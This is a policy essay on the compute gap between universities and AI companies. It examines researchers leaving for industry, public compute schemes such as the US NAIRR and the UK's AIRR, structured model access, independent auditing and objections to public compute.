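Universities may also be losing the people who could do this testing. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) follows 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking publications to US census records. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. Researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. More GPUs won't keep researchers at universities if they leave mainly for higher pay.

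*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found a major shift of computer scientists to top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. It also compared authors whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference with similar authors whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm within one to three years by two to six percentage points. Companies therefore recruit many of the people whose work has just succeeded, which could weaken academic research even if every university had plenty of compute.

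Pay and compute are hard to separate, because researchers may move to companies partly to get access to better machines. Besiroglu and colleagues list salaries, computing resources and private datasets among the ways companies attract academics. Access to new models may now be another. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Chandar (2026) note that company researchers use models months ahead of anything the public can see, and warn that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern AI.

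When academic researchers move to AI companies, outside testing loses people who can publish independently. A professor without GPUs can still study a released model and publish what goes wrong. If that professor joins the company that made the model, they may have all the compute and internal data they need, but the company can decide what they publish.

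## Proposed remedies and what they have delivered

Besiroglu and colleagues propose four remedies. Public compute and open science, mainly the sharing of trained models, would help academics who can't afford to build large models. Structured access would let outside researchers study companies' private models under controls that the developer sets. Third-party auditing, in which an independent body checks a developer's claims about its system, would cover testing that academics are unlikely to be able to do.

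They did not ask for universities to have as much compute as companies. They wanted governments to direct public compute to research that companies are likely to neglect:

- testing large models and working out what happens inside them (interpretability);
- making models that use a lot of compute safer, more secure and more robust;
- building open models for problems with little commercial return, such as neglected tropical diseases, climate change and languages with little digital text;
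- trying uncertain ideas with large possible rewards, especially ones that draw on traditionally academic fields.

By this standard, a public scheme could succeed even while industry's lead grows, as long as the compute goes to the right projects.

### Access to models as well as compute

Some of this reasoning comes from an earlier proposal for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a planned US scheme to give academics compute and data. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (2022), Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued that the NAIRR should also offer access to trained models. The post appeared on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Lennart Heim later coauthored the 2024 paper.

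Companies were expected to keep their best models on their own computers and offer them through APIs. A company that gives away copies of a model finds it harder to charge for it or to prevent misuse. Academics would then need API access to study the most important models, however many GPUs they had.

Access is also much cheaper than training. Google's language model PaLM cost an estimated $9–17 million to train. A study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 probably used no more than 10,000 prompts and 10,000 replies, each about 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). At $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, those 400,000 tokens would have cost $24. Anderljung and his coauthors allowed $100 per study to be safe. They estimated that the United States had about 19,000 doctoral students in AI, so giving each student $500, enough for five such studies, would cost $9.5 million, about as much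 as training a single large model.

AI agents cost more to test, and $500 would not cover running a typical agent through eight benchmarks. But paying for access to a model is still far cheaper than training one.

Under this proposal, NAIRR would host some models itself and pass requests to companies that preferred to host their own. Researchers could spend their compute budgets on both kinds. The API would let them train a model further and compare it with others, and might eventually let them analyse its inner workings without receiving a copy. Most models would be easy to access, but researchers would have to apply to use those with a high potential for misuse, and NAIRR would monitor for suspicious activity.

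The difficulty is that companies would have to agree. Anderljung and colleagues suggested paying them, protecting their models with strong cybersecurity, and appealing to their wish for public trust. They also suggested starting with models from academics, who have less reason to refuse. GovAI (2023) made a similar recommendation for the UK's national research computers, arguing that access to companies' models may allow scrutiny more directly than compute does.

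### The US National AI Research Resource

NAIRR began as a pilot, which supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* They came from all 50 states. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million for an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre is still working out how the permanent resource will operate, so it isn't yet clear how much compute researchers will get or who will qualify.

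The pilot's 900 teams are a useful start but few for a country of this size. If each team had included five of the 19,000 doctoral students in the 2022 estimate, the pilot would have reached about a quarter of them. The true share is probably lower because the 900 teams include educators.

ACCESS, an older NSF programme, allocates time on research computers. It approves small requests quickly, which suits a first project, and puts large ones through competitive review. It has served more than 2,000 institutions, but its current award ends in 2027.

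A scheme open to everyone can still mostly serve people who already have resources. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the roughly 150 R1 universities, the most research-intensive in the United States, made up about 71% of users of these national systems and used about three-quarters of the computing time. These universities also employ a large share of the country's researchers, so their share of users might be high even if every researcher had an equal chance of getting compute. Determining whether the system favours them would require data on how many researchers at each kind of university wanted compute and how many got it.

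Smaller institutions may be at a disadvantage. Preparing a large allocation request takes time, and a lecturer with heavy teaching duties and no support staff has little of it. Spending also varies among R1 universities. In states that receive special NSF support because they win little federal research money, the median R1 university spent $6.1 million on computing research in 2024, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere. Small, quick allocations would probably help researchers at these institutions more than a larger total would, if they know about them.

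### The UK's AI Research Resource

The UK has built its AI Research Resource (AIRR) around two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. The government published a baseline evaluation of AIRR by the consultancy London Economics in November 2026. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the first stage had £250 million of investment and that 43 universities ran 414 projects. A government notice, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (June 2025), put the cost of the first phase at £300 million.

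The evaluators judged the early stages a clear success and called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable" for a government infrastructure project. The vast majority of surveyed users thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths reported that it had led to new innovations, products or services.

The respondents had received free computing time and had good reason to want more. A survey of users also leaves out anyone who applied without success or never heard of the scheme, and it can't show how much of the research would have happened anyway on other machines. Comparing successful applicants with similar ones who narrowly missed out would provide stronger evidence.

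UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, has offered the computing time in fixed amounts. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* call offers 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months, and UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offers larger awards for scientific research. Dividing by the roughly 4,380 hours in six months gives the number of GPUs that each award would keep running day and night:

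| Award | GPU-hours | GPUs in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| Innovator route | 50,000–150,000 | 11–34 |
| AI for Science | 200,000–1,000,000 | 46–228 |

A typical academic could use four GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that training the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia takes about 6,100 GPU-hours on H100s, so even the smallest award, if used on Isambard-AI, would cover eight such runs. That is enough for controlled comparisons of training methods that few university groups could otherwise attempt. However, the innovator route provides no money, so it does not address the shortage of engineers.

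AIRR's larger awards go to subjects such as nuclear fusion, materials science and medical research. Medical research is close to the public-interest work that Besiroglu and colleagues had in mind, but none of these subjects has much to do with testing companies' models or explaining how they work. AIRR may therefore be very useful to scientists without doing much for the scrutiny of AI.

AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the evaluation. But the evaluators warned that capacity was already starting to constrain demand, particularly because of allocations through Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund that gives compute to start-ups. University researchers may have to compete with those companies for time on the machines.

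#### How large the UK system is

Isambard-AI has 5,444 H100 GPUs, about 0.03% of the world total, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI alone was using about 320 times Isambard-AI's compute in December 2025.

The government plans to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. Twenty times Isambard-AI would be about 109,000 H100s. If the plan succeeds, the whole of British public research will have roughly as much compute in 2030 as OpenAI was using at the end of 2023 (103,000 H100-equivalents).

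AIRR doesn't have to serve chatbot users, so it is fairer to judge it by whether it can meet the needs of British researchers. The evidence on those needs is poor. The consultancy Technopolis found that national facilities provide just under a third of the compute that UK academics use. Its survey probably over-represents people who already use those facilities, so the true share may be lower.

Technopolis also estimates current demand at 33–40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. If these figures cover the UK alone, meeting even the lower estimate of current demand would take 3.8 million H100s running continuously, more than a fifth of the world's total. That seems implausibly high for British users today, so the forecast is a weak basis for deciding how much to build.

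### Open models and conference rules

Sharing a trained model spreads the benefit of public compute, because one group pays for the training and others can use it. Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of BigScience, an international project that trained the multilingual language model BLOOM and released it in 2022. GENCI, a public body that supplies computing to French researchers, supported the project. BigScience's contributors were volunteers or had agreements with their employers.

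Two years after GPT-3, a public research project trained BLOOM, a model of about the same size, with 176 billion parameters. Researchers who download such a model can inspect its parameters and keep using the same version indefinitely, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that it hosts. But a model of this size doesn't fit in the memory of a typical academic's four GPUs without heavy compression, so releasing models openly helps more when researchers also have somewhere to run them.

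Conferences could reduce academics' disadvantage without providing any compute. A position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, proposes benchmark tracks for methods that use little compute. It would also require researchers to compare their methods with a simple, low-compute baseline. This would show readers when a method that needs a thousand GPUs barely beats one that needs two.

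The paper's other proposal, standardised reporting of compute and energy use, would help fix the patchy disclosure that weakens nearly all research on the compute divide. These rules would cost little and could make small-scale research easier to publish, but they would not help a group that wants to study behaviour found only in very large models. The paper also argues that cheaper hardware and occasional cloud credits will not solve the problem by themselves.

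### Structured access and auditing

OpenAI and Meta ran early structured access programmes for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, which let researchers at universities, governments and civil society groups work with the models. No standard rules existed for such programmes when Besiroglu and colleagues wrote, and they left several design questions open:

- Which limits on using, modifying and copying a model protect the developer's intellectual property but still allow thorough research?
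- How can researchers at less well-known institutions get a fair share of the access?
- Who should prevent misuse, and who is responsible if it happens?
- How should the rules change as the technology does?

One proposal was for NAIRR to write a standard protocol for early access to companies' models. The hardest question is what access companies should give, because the most useful kinds, such as a view of a model's parameters or training data, are often those they least want to give. Fairness matters too, since a programme that admits only famous laboratories would reproduce the inequality that public compute is meant to reduce. In 2026 early access still depended on companies' goodwill.

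Auditing can go further than structured access because an auditor may see a company's internal records as well as its model. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended a task force to study who should pay for audits, which systems to audit first, and how to protect trade secrets. They also wanted standard procedures that would work across companies and countries but could change as AI develops.

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Outsiders can track how quickly released models improve, but they would struggle to find the cause without internal information. METR had Anthropic's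 cooperation but still concluded that the company's own August risk report had understated the acceleration.

Anthropic still controlled what the public could see. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but a company worried about competitors would also have given it. Readers have to rely on METR's reading of evidence they can't check. Requiring companies to send the unredacted report to a regulator or a second auditor would reduce this problem without giving competitors the details.

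### Objections to public compute

Critics worry that public money will flow to the companies that already dominate AI. Davies and Vipra (2025) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts for *Computing Commons*, a study of public compute schemes published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. They found the risk clearest when governments give researchers vouchers for commercial cloud services, because these may subsidise the largest providers. Publicly owned computers avoid the rental fees, but governments must still buy chips for them, and Isambard-AI uses Nvidia's.

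Davies and Vipra recommend keeping industry lobbyists away from the design of public schemes, attaching conditions to the use of public compute, and combining public compute with other measures against market concentration. These steps could limit how much large companies benefit, though no research computer is likely to change the chip market much. Who owns the GPUs may matter little to a researcher who needs 50 of them for a month, as long as they suit the work. But Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reports that overstretched public supercomputers in Australia are forcing academics to use private facilities that may not suit their needs.

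Public systems also fall behind quickly. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world supercomputer rankings, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. AIRR's planned twentyfold expansion over five years won't necessarily reverse this, because it multiplies capacity by only about 1.8 a year, no faster than public capacity was already growing in the data of Pilz and colleagues. The rate they found for private capacity would produce a more than 140-fold increase over five years.

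Davies and Vipra suggest that governments set long-term targets and budgets but stay flexible about how to meet them, to avoid being tied to one generation of hardware. Falling down the rankings also matters less if the aim isn't to match industry. A five-year-old machine can still train small models for controlled experiments, but it may not be able to run the newest open models, which testers would most want to examine.

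More academic compute could make AI more capable as well as safer. Through its innovator route, UKRI seeks projects that "will expand AI capabilities and push current AI boundaries", which is similar to what companies already do. In its comments on the plans for NAIRR, GovAI recommended extra review of projects that need larger amounts of compute. Small projects could then start quickly, while reviewers concentrated on the larger ones that might produce a dangerous model.

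This risk looks small given the size of the awards. A million hours on an H100, at 40% of peak speed, comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. In March 2025, the Colossus supercomputer could have done that in five hours. An academic group with the largest AIRR award is therefore very unlikely to train a model that rivals the best commercial ones. But it could discover and publish a more efficient training method, which companies with far more compute could then use. Reviewing projects by the amount of compute they need would miss this possibility, because a small experiment can also produce such a method.
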